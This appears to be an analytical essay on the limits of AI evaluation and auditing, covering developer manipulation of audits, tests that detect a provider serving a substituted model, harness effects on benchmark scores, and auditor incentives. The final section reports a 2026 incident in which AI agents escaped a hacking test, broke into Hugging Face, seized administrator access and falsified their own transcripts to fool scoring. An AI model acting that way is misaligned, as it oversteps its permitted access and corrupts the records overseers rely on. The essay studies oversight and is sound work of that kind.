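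In their 2024 paper, Godinot and colleagues also tested 500 settings of four kinds of model on data about students, criminal defendants and incomes, with an auditor who had asked about 10% of the cases. More flexible models left more room for manipulation. On the two larger datasets, the settings that predicted best were not especially flexible, so an honest company would probably have chosen a model that was easy to audit. But a company that wanted to evade the audit could choose the most manipulable setting and, in most cases, lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. They conclude that regulators need more than black-box access, and the Commission can now demand that further access.

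These results concern yes-or-no decisions on a fixed list of cases. A frontier model can receive an endless variety of prompts and may answer the same prompt differently each time, so an examiner cannot hold the developer to earlier answers as strictly. That probably makes the examiner's position worse. But a developer is unlikely to retrain a model just to misbehave on every question the examiner left out, and more likely to update it for ordinary commercial reasons.

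### The bouncer problem

When a result looks odd, an examiner often asks the developer to explain it. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) ask whether a remote service's explanations can show that it does not discriminate. They compare the service to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away because of their skin colour but gives an acceptable reason, such as their white shoes. The person can check that they are wearing white shoes, but not whether the bouncer lets in other people who wear them.

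An online service can automate this lie. It first makes its decision using a feature it wants to hide, such as age. It then builds a second model that does not use age but reaches the same decision in this one case, and explains that model to the user. The explanation fits the decision but describes a model the service does not use. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a suitable second model always exists, so a single explanation can never expose the lie. Half of all possible models that do not use the hidden features would reach the same decision.

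A second request may expose a service that hides its use of a feature such as age. If a 49-year-old and a 62-year-old who are alike in every permitted respect get different decisions, the service must be using something other than the permitted features. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an "incoherent pair" and prove that every service that relies on a hidden feature has at least one, but finding it could require searching every possible input.

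To see how hard the search might be, the researchers trained 30 neural networks on data about 1,000 German bank customers. They then took 50 customers and swapped employment, age, foreign status, and a combined entry for sex and personal status between them. Swapping all four features at once changed the predicted credit risk in 4.25% of cases, and swapping only sex and personal status changed it in 0.27%. They calculate that to be 99% confident that the service was not discriminating, a user would need to test 160 pairs when swapping all four features and 2,555 when swapping only sex and personal status. Using the average rates alone gives roughly 110 and 1,700 pairs, but even those are a lot for one customer to test, and the service might block anyone who sent so many requests.

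A regulator could easily send thousands of requests, but it would have to know which features to vary. With a frontier model, the possible hidden causes are much harder to list. If the developer blames a low virology score on a fault in the harness, the examiner would learn more by fixing the fault and rerunning the test than by asking for a longer explanation.

### Manipulation and honest error

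These proofs assume a company that wants to deceive the auditor and show whether it could succeed. They are not evidence that any AI developer does this. They also leave out most of what might deter a developer, such as fines and the risk that an employee will talk.

But an examination can go wrong in the same ways without any intent to deceive. A developer might give the examiner an account on a dedicated server so that long tests run smoothly, while customers get a compressed version of the model at busy times. The examiner's requests would never reach the compressed version, so the examiner could not detect it, just as if the developer had recognised those requests and deliberately routed them elsewhere. Finding a mismatch therefore does not prove that the developer was dishonest.

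A developer can also distort the overall picture while answering every question truthfully. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) models a developer that sees which test results an auditor plans to follow up and shifts its safety work towards those risks. The tested risks may then fall while others get less attention. This could happen under the AI Act, because a request for access has to state its purpose.

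### A supervisor who needs the next invitation

An examiner might not report everything it finds. The economist Jean Tirole modelled this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) with three parties: a principal who wants something done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who watches the agent and reports to the principal. If the supervisor finds evidence that would cost the agent money, the agent may offer the supervisor part of that money to stay silent. Tirole argues that such coalitions can considerably reduce both the supervisor's effort and communication within the organisation.

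The principal can prevent the deal by making an honest report worth at least as much to the supervisor as silence. *Risk Averse Supervisors and the Efficiency of Collusion* (Faure-Grimaud et al., 2005) uses a later version of the model and finds that the principal always prefers to prevent collusion, but that doing so costs more when the supervisor is more risk-averse. A small evaluator that depends on a few developers for its work is probably very risk-averse.

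For a voluntary evaluator of AI models, the public is in effect the principal and the developer is the agent. The evaluator needs the developer's consent for its next examination, so the developer can influence it without offering a bribe. Suppose the next contract is worth $500,000, and a damning report would cut the chance of getting it from 90% to 60%. Publishing the report would then cost the evaluator $150,000 on average, even if nobody at the developer mentioned the contract. OpenAI's assurance that it does not pay assessors according to their results would not remove this cost, because it comes from the possible loss of the next contract.

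*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes an agreement to misreport a finding from a payment to stop looking. In its model, the principal can ignore the second type if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Testing a frontier model thoroughly is expensive, so the second type may matter more for AI evaluations. An evaluator who wanted to stay on good terms with a developer could choose easier tests or spend less time on elicitation without writing anything false in the report.

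But a developer that wants a favourable report to convince customers or governments has reason to choose an evaluator known for publishing bad news. This works better if readers can tell a thorough test from a superficial one, and the developer often controls the information they need to judge this.

The Commission does not need a developer's consent for its next examination, so it should feel less of this pressure, although regulators can still be captured. The experts it appoints are more exposed to the pressure if they hope to work for developers later.

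## Experiments on substituted models, borrowed tools and auditors' pay

Proofs about dishonest companies show what could go wrong in an examination, but not how often a real test would catch it. Researchers have measured how often tests catch substituted models, and other experiments cover the tools, access and pay that examiners depend on. Most of the examiners in these studies are academics or voluntary evaluators. Only the last experiment, on pollution audits in India, involved a regulator.

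### Checking which model an API serves

Many companies rent out access to open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone can download. A company can save money by quantising the model, i.e. storing its weights less precisely, but this slightly changes the model's answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test that lets an ordinary customer check for such changes. Because the same model's answers vary, the test compares sets of answers rather than single ones, and checks whether two sets could plausibly have come from the same model.

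The tester first picks some prompts. In the main experiments there were 25, each a snippet of a Wikipedia article for the model to continue. The tester then collects about ten continuations of each prompt from the API and another ten from a trusted copy of the model with the same settings, which makes 250 from each source. For every pair of continuations of the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word). The tester then calculates

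(average agreement within the trusted set) + (average agreement within the API's set) − 2 × (average agreement between the two sets)

If both sets come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. If two continuations from the same source agree at 12 positions on average, but two from different sources agree at only 9, the result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6.

Two sets from the same model will also differ a little by chance. To find out how much, the tester can pool all 500 continuations, split them at random into two new sets and repeat the calculation, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits produce a result as large as the original, the tester concludes that the API is serving something else. An honest company then has about a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged.

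In simulations, the test detected quantised and watermarked versions of five models with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much weaker against the mildest quantisation, from 32 bits per weight to 16. It detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the models were fine-tuned on computer code and the prompts came from Wikipedia. When the researchers substituted a completely different model, the test always detected the change, except with some pairs of Llama models, where it did so about three times in four.

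Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per test. They used a stricter threshold, with a 1% chance of a false alarm, and accepted either of two common levels of precision. Eleven services still differed from the weights that Meta had published. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. The test cannot show why a service differs, and a software error could have the same effect as deliberate cost-cutting. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose services all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say none of the companies learned of the research before publication.

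### Substitutions that escape the test

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, looked for ways to defeat this test and several others. One was to substitute the model for only some requests. When a quantised version of a large Llama model answered 20% of the requests, the test flagged a substitution about as rarely as it would have for an honest company. With smaller models, it caught the quantised version less than 20% of the time, even when that version answered every request.

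These results are much worse than the median that Gao and colleagues reported. That median also covers watermarks and stronger quantisation, which may be easier to detect. Cai and colleagues relied on random splits to judge significance, which can make the test less sensitive than drawing extra samples from the trusted copy. It is unclear whether these differences explain the whole gap, so an examiner should measure the test's sensitivity on the model in question before relying on a pass.

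Other checks did no better at detecting quantisation. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a large Llama model scored 78.2% at full precision and 77.8% when quantised. The quantised version scored higher on a set of difficult science questions. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise a quantised model by its writing, but they were no more accurate than guessing, although similar classifiers in earlier research had told entirely different models apart about 98% of the time. Asking a model for its name usually reveals its family at best, and a hidden instruction to claim another name made this check fail in most cases.

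A company can also recognise test prompts and use the genuine model only for those. The detection formula implies that sending more test prompts would not help in that case.

Honest companies can also fail a check. Cai and colleagues set two models to always choose the most likely token, which should remove the randomness, and compared the output of several APIs with that of their own copies. Across 100 prompts, the answers never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software. The probabilities a model assigns to each token are more informative and can reveal even quantisation, but they also vary somewhat between machines, and a company can stop supplying them. In March 2025, OpenAI's API gave the probabilities of up to 20 tokens at each position, and Anthropic's gave none. Cai and colleagues consider hardware attestation the most robust remedy, if companies adopt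 it.

All of these comparisons need a trusted reference. Gao and colleagues could use the weights that Meta had published, but only the developer has the weights of a closed model. Two papers from 2026 instead use the official API as the reference and test unofficial services that claim to pass requests on to it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three such services, along with a separate method that identifies models by their characteristic responses. At one service, the supposed GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both gave answers to mathematics and science questions that differed statistically from the official ones. According to the paper, a pass would not certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the samples collected.

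*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares services with reference "fingerprints" of 16 models from 10 families. Besides detecting a substitution, the method is meant to identify the model actually answering and estimate what share of requests it receives. This addresses the partial substitution that defeated the earlier test.

Both papers help a customer who trusts the developer but not the reseller. An examiner who doubts the developer needs a reference that doesn't come from the developer alone. A regulator with the Commission's powers could obtain the weights, run them on hardware it controls, and compare the answers with those the public API gives an ordinary customer account. A developer that had supplied the wrong weights could pass only by serving the same wrong model to its customers or by recognising the regulator's account.

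But because the test can detect light fine-tuning, it would almost certainly find a difference between a helpful-only model and the public version, and everyone already expects one. The regulator would also need the released checkpoint, with the same standing instructions and filters, for a meaningful comparison. Even then, a match would not be direct evidence about the helpful-only version.

### One model, two scores

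An examiner with the right model can still get a misleading result from the wrong harness. The clearest recent example comes from ARC Prize, an independent organisation that tests AI models through the developers' APIs and has no legal powers over them. Its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple-looking puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how few actions the player takes compared with people.

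In July 2026, OpenAI objected to how ARC Prize had tested its model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew beyond 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game afresh at each move, with only a list of past moves and some brief notes. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One kept the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised a long history instead of cutting it off. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

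ARC Prize tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways. Its Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the following scores and costs (to the nearest $1,000) on a set of semi-private games:

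| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

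Astra's best scores, 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in OpenAI's setup, come from different levels of reasoning effort. At the same level, the two harnesses' scores differ by 36 points at "max" and 45 points at "high". The harness matters more than the reasoning effort. With effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's setup, well above its best result in the Standard harness.

Both scores are useful. The Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare when given the same minimal help, and whether a model can select what to remember on its own. The Provider Adapter harness shows what the model can do with the memory features its developer built for it, which is closer to what a customer gets.

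Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the Standard harness, and so credited the new model with an improvement that partly came from a different harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that TNW's own launch coverage had made this comparison. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes between results from the two harnesses.

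An examiner who has only a neutral harness may therefore understate what a model can do. This could be a serious mistake for a dangerous capability, because someone misusing the product would also have the developer's memory features. With only the developer's harness, the examiner may overstate what the model can do in other software, or its lead over a competitor tested in a plainer setup.

The developer's incentives also matter. OpenAI had a good commercial reason to find out why its model was scoring badly at puzzle games. If the same model scored badly on a virology test, the developer would have less reason to investigate, because correcting the score might delay the release. The examiner would then have to find the better settings itself.

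An examiner may also see less with a borrowed harness. In the Standard harness, ARC Prize could read the notes that Astra carried from one move to the next. In the borrowed one, OpenAI's software preserved a reasoning state that ARC Prize could not see. An examiner looking for deliberate underperformance might prefer the weaker Standard harness for that reason, but should probably use both.

This experiment compared two complete setups. The Provider Adapter harness changes both how the model keeps its reasoning and how it handles long histories, so the scores don't measure the effect of each change separately. The table also covers only one model playing games with fixed rules. The gap could be much smaller for short questions, where the model has little to remember.

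### Trading access for data or computing power

Developers are often more willing to grant an examiner extra queries than access to the model's internals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how far extra queries can replace internal access. Their seven-step procedure is easiest to follow with an example, such as detecting when a language model lies.

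1. Choose what the auditor wants to know. Here, it is whether a given reply is a lie.
2. Choose a measure of success. Here, it is the probability that the auditor rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
3. Design a "probe", a small neural network that does the auditor's work. It learns from examples that the researchers have already labelled as lies or honest replies.
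4. Define the resources. Access ranges from the text of the reply, through the probabilities of its words, to the model's internal layers. Data is the number of replies to learn from, and computing power is the size of the probe.
5. Train and test the probe with every combination of resources.
6. Repeat this with different probe designs and keep the best result for each combination.
7. Draw curves that connect the combinations with equal results. If one curve includes a combination with much access and little data and another with little access and much data, the auditor can trade one for the other.

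The lie detection experiments used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. An auditor with 3,000 replies but no access to the model's internal layers scored 0.90 on average, while one with only 100 replies and access to a single layer scored 0.92. Thirty times as much data therefore did not quite make up for the missing layer, except in Mistral's model, where extra data could replace access to the internal layers. An auditor with both the layer and 3,000 replies scored 0.98. Access to further layers added almost nothing, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

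The balance was different for the other two tasks, in which the researchers audited small yes-or-no classifiers they had trained themselves. One task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large, whereas deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the classifier's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

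The other task was to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only the yes-or-no answer did no better than guessing, however much data and computing power it had. Seeing the raw score behind the answer improved the auditor's result by 0.08 on average, and the internal layer closest to the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer closest to the input added 0.05, perhaps because it retains more information about what the developer actually fed into the model. Black-box access was also insufficient in the theoretical results on manipulated answers.

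More access did not always help. When Goyal and colleagues tested the lie detectors on kinds of lies not used in training, the average score of the best-equipped probes fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, in which a model under pressure gives a different answer from its normal one, two of the detectors did no better than guessing. More training data often made the results on new lies slightly worse, probably because the probe had adapted too closely to the old ones. An examiner looking for deliberate underperformance in a frontier model would face much the same difficulty, because it would rarely have labelled examples of that behaviour.

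The study uses "computing power" to mean the size of the probe, which never had more than a few hundred thousand parameters, and not the budget for running the model. The results therefore don't show whether more API credits could make up for shallow access when an examiner is trying to elicit a dangerous capability. The researchers also had full access and all the correct answers, which they needed to draw the curves but which a real auditor lacks. They assumed that the developer supplied real internal data, even in the task where the data came from the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues think that inventing consistent data for many layers would be harder than changing a single answer, but they did not test a developer who tried.

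### Changing how auditors are paid

An examiner with the right model, tools and access may still choose not to report a bad result. The best experimental evidence on this comes from audits of industrial pollution. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire private auditors, who measure the plants' emissions and report them to the state regulator. The rules already included safeguards. For example, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of an auditor who filed false reports.

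Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a reform at 473 plants over two years. They chose about half of the plants at random and changed four things there:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could no longer choose.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was probably less than the cost of taking all the measurements.
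- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

The researchers also sent engineers to a sample of plants under the old system. For particulates in the air, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings lay just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant meeting the standard.

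The reform reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at plants in the reformed group. This suggests that the reform changed what auditors did, rather than merely attracting more honest ones.

Six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. A few plants with extremely high readings under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme values, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants probably responded most because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. It had cut off the utilities of about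 10% of the plants in the year before the study, so an honest report of high pollution could lead to a harsh penalty.

The experiment cannot show which safeguard worked, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. Separating the effects would have required groups with only random assignment, only central payment, only repeat checks, and various combinations, and 473 plants were too few for that. The safeguards may also depend on each other, so adding up their separate effects might be misleading even if someone had measured them. If nobody checked their work, auditors could take a higher fee without doing better audits. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the checks.

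The evidence on one part of the reform, the bonus for accuracy, is weaker. When the bonus began in the second year, reported pollution in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. But the researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonus, so something else that changed at the new year could have contributed.

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, and that the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors if the scheme had run longer. The reform would also be harder to apply to AI, because few organisations can test a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to choose from. Learning a developer's systems takes time, so a regulator would probably have to assign an evaluator for several years, as the researchers suggest for financial auditors.

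Repeat checks may be easier to copy. A regulator could have a second team rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests without announcing which ones. The developer would have to keep the same checkpoint available, and the second team should have its own harness, or it might repeat the first team's mistakes. An AI evaluator who uses the developer's tools is less independent than a pollution inspector, who brings instruments to the plant.

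### Questions without an answer key

In most of these experiments, the researchers could count mistakes because they had something close to a correct answer to check against: Meta's weights, replies already labelled as lies, or a second reading from the same chimney. These experiments therefore left out disputes with no clear answer, where a developer's influence may be hardest to resist.

Suppose an agent leaves its test environment and the developer's engineers say it misunderstood an instruction. The examiner must decide whether to accept that explanation, how prominently to report the event and whether it shows a dangerous tendency. Reasonable experts could disagree about all three. A second team that reran the test and got the same transcript would still have to interpret it.

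Researchers could test part of this problem by giving two groups of evaluators the same transcripts, letting only one group hear the developer's explanation, and comparing their conclusions. None of the studies here did anything like this. A difference between the groups would not prove undue influence, because the explanation might be correct. An experiment lasting a few days would also miss pressures that build up over years, such as friendships with the developer's staff or the hope of another contract.

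## The six-day investigation at OpenAI in summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, to study how the agents had behaved.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt were voluntary evaluators with no legal powers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their working conditions in detail as well as their findings, so readers can see how most of the limits on their access affected the result.

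### The terms

The team and OpenAI agreed the terms on 29 July, the day the first visit began. The investigation would answer seven questions:

- Which models took part, and what did OpenAI use them for?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

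In an earlier blog post, METR had suggested questions much like the first six, and OpenAI asked for the one about the test. OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts the team read came from 7 July or later.

The team could read the logs only in OpenAI's San Francisco offices, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. They could not search OpenAI's systems, so OpenAI's staff extracted the datasets they asked for. They also asked to speak to the staff investigating the incident, and interviewed nine of them in some depth. The team took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits. OpenAI could redact any non-public information in the report, except for a general description of the scope and terms.

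OpenAI also controlled how fast the team could work. It capped the analysis at 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit, then raised the limit to 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third. If the average transcript had five million tokens, reading 1,300 of them once would take nearly three hours at the first limit and about 16 minutes at the last. Because the analysis involved so much material about hacking, safety filters initially interfered with it, and OpenAI had to switch them off.

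### Three visits

The original plan was for one visit of two days. OpenAI invited the team back twice, which brought the total to six days.

| Visit | Data | What the team could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more; the full log of the agents' message board arrived late on the last day | Nothing with confidence, because they did not know how complete the data was |
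| 5–6 August | The same data, with more time to study it | The main types of message and a clearer view of the agents' reasoning, but most of the activity in the attack was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in total | How the agents organised themselves, and that some had altered their own transcripts |

After the first visit, the team proposed a broader set of data but offered to publish without it if the report could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead with the existing data, saying it would need substantial time to assemble the rest.

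On the second visit, the team learned that OpenAI had found the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much the search had missed, the team drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team found the transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI did the same for about 300 messages about the attack, found the transcripts for a quarter of them, and estimated that the transcripts it had covered about 30% of the activity.

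The team discovered the gap because they could randomly sample a second record of the same events, the message log. Without it, they might have had no way of knowing that most of the activity was missing.

OpenAI then collected 1,196 transcripts with a much simpler search for any agent in the test that had used the main message board between 7 and 13 July. Some of these were already in the earlier set. When the team traced another 100 random messages, it found the exact action behind 93 and believed it knew which agent had written each of six more. With one miss in 100, an examiner can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the messages came from agents missing from the dataset.

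However, this test covered only one message board. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the messages the agents had exchanged through the same software system, but the team did not check this figure carefully. Agents had also exchanged some information elsewhere. Many transcripts had small gaps, so Wijk and colleagues estimated their coverage of activity on the board at a little over 90%.

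The larger dataset changed the report considerably, and all the graphs and most of the analysis come from the third visit. According to *the hugging face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), the team discovered on the second-to-last day that the agents had tried to alter their own transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsified entries. The team also realised that a word they had taken for a project stage was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. Cotra told The Indian Express that they understood the agents' complex organisation only on the last day. If the investigation had ended after the second visit, the report would probably have missed both findings.

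### What the scope left out

The day before the terms were agreed, METR published its view that such an investigation should let outside experts run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The agreement with OpenAI left out three of METR's topics: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how their training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. The seven questions were mainly about what the models had done rather than about the company.

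The public has to rely largely on OpenAI's account for the rest. On 26 August, the same day the team published, OpenAI released a technical report covering events from May onwards. According to that report, an internal team noticed around 26 May that agents were using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about the hacking test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a server, and shut it down. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days later. It did not find evidence linking its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

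The May warning came before the period OpenAI had set. The June and July alerts fell within it, but none of the seven questions covered how staff had responded. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signs could have led it to act sooner. An outside examiner might have asked who saw those signs, what they knew and why the tests continued.

OpenAI also reports that on 19 July, after the attack, agents gained control of a cluster of the company's computers and potentially exposed part of its internal infrastructure to the internet. The investigation did not cover this either.

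Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's reassurances about its products either. OpenAI says that the incident did not affect customer data, and that models running with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions can be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the hacking test. OpenAI also ran its automatic review system on some of the transcripts from the incident and found that the system would have flagged many dangerous actions. These claims may be correct, but they help OpenAI commercially because they suggest that its customers are much safer than the incident implies.

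OpenAI says it engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, so outsiders may have checked some of its account. But it hired CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers, which gives the public less assurance than an examination by outsiders who publish their own conclusions.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face's post-mortem includes code and evidence from its systems, whereas OpenAI's report contains no code and omits the exact prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues summarize the prompt, which required the agents to exploit one specified flaw in each target program and counted any other route as a failure. Hugging Face's own records of the attack can help an outsider check what happened on its servers, but they contain little about decisions inside OpenAI.

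### The missing model

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public. The team could not query the internal model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it limited the team to reading records of what the agents had already done.

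The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. They conclude that such tasks push agents towards cheating, which is plausible. But to measure the effect, they would have had to run the same model on solvable and impossible tasks, which they could not do. They also could not test whether a clearer instruction or visible monitoring would have stopped the agents.

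The team also had no independent way to verify which model it was examining. OpenAI told the team that it had not intended to release the model, and redacted some of the context about how the model had been trained and used. The team understood that the model was neither a helpful-only version nor one built to demonstrate dangerous behaviour, but could not confirm this by testing it.

Because the agents had escaped, the European Commission might have been able to demand the model under the AI Act, but the Commission would have needed somewhere safe to run it.

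### Transcripts that the agents had altered

Even the record of past behaviour was not fully reliable. The agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. According to their recorded reasoning, they did this to fool the test's automatic scoring, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. All the falsified entries the team found were small experiments and easy to recognise. But the automated search missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the main message board, so the true number is probably higher.

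OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the team saw no sign of redaction. The attestation does not cover changes made by the agents, which OpenAI might not have noticed. The team found no case in which an agent had successfully rewritten earlier entries, and thought they would have seen some intermediate attempts if more ambitious tampering had occurred. They also had only limited evidence from after 13 July. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had obtained administrator access to the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues considered it unlikely that agents had materially altered the copy, but could not rule it out.

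Financial auditors have established rules for testing records their clients produce, while this team had to devise its own checks within a few days. Even a regulator with the power to seize every file would have received the same altered transcripts. It would have needed to compare them with logs the agents could not reach, or with records from another party, such as Hugging Face.

### Analysis by a model that took part

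The three researchers could not read all 1,300 transcripts in six days because many ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used by about 5% of the agents in the attack. These analysis agents searched the full dataset for 12 kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages. The researchers read selected passages and checked what they could, but they did not have time to read much of the output from some searches.

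The analysis agents made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two datasets.

More worryingly, the model tended to accept the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission. Greenblatt jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", and Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous".

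The team also could not rule out deliberate deception by the model. They found no specific instance of it, but the attack had shown that GPT-5.6 Sol would cooperate with other agents in activities it knew were unwanted.

Relying on the model's judgment weakens some conclusions more than others. It has little effect on the count of messages on the board, but the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans depends on it heavily, because a sympathetic model could easily overlook the evidence. Wijk and colleagues say that their searches cannot rule out much stronger examples. OpenAI's researchers also had the impression that deception was rare, but their agreement adds little if they used similar tools to read the same logs.

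An examiner could measure this weakness by planting transcripts with known deception in the dataset and counting how many the model finds. People could also read a small random sample in full, or a model from another developer could repeat some of the searches. For the last check, OpenAI would have had to allow a competitor's model to read its logs.

Wijk and colleagues say they were less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people could investigate by hand. They also say an investigation of this size would have been infeasible in the time available without AI.

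### Redactions and editing

Between 1 and 21 August, the team sent OpenAI six versions of the report, and OpenAI responded with four rounds of comments. The team had begun the first draft on OpenAI's premises and could edit it elsewhere only after OpenAI sent it to their outside accounts. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication.

The team and OpenAI tried to agree on wording for each important redaction. The published report says, for example, where OpenAI removed details of the internal model's training. OpenAI also allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the team's private report contained more than 100. Wijk and colleagues paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets.

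The team states at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let them describe it, they could have used this statement to warn readers. They had less freedom in a separate review of OpenAI's monitoring, where they could not independently disclose redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

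Readers still have to trust the team's judgment of what was important. The statement also covers only removed information, but the team changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to other feedback from OpenAI. Some of these changes probably made the report more accurate, since OpenAI's staff knew the systems better, but readers cannot tell whether the changes also softened any criticism.

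Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR's work depends on good relationships with developers, and that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators after future incidents. These concerns affected their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their substantive claims. Their position resembles that of Tirole's supervisor, who may lose something by reporting bad news. But METR may also have a public-spirited reason for restraint, since a harsh report could lead other companies to keep investigators out.

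### Was it independent?

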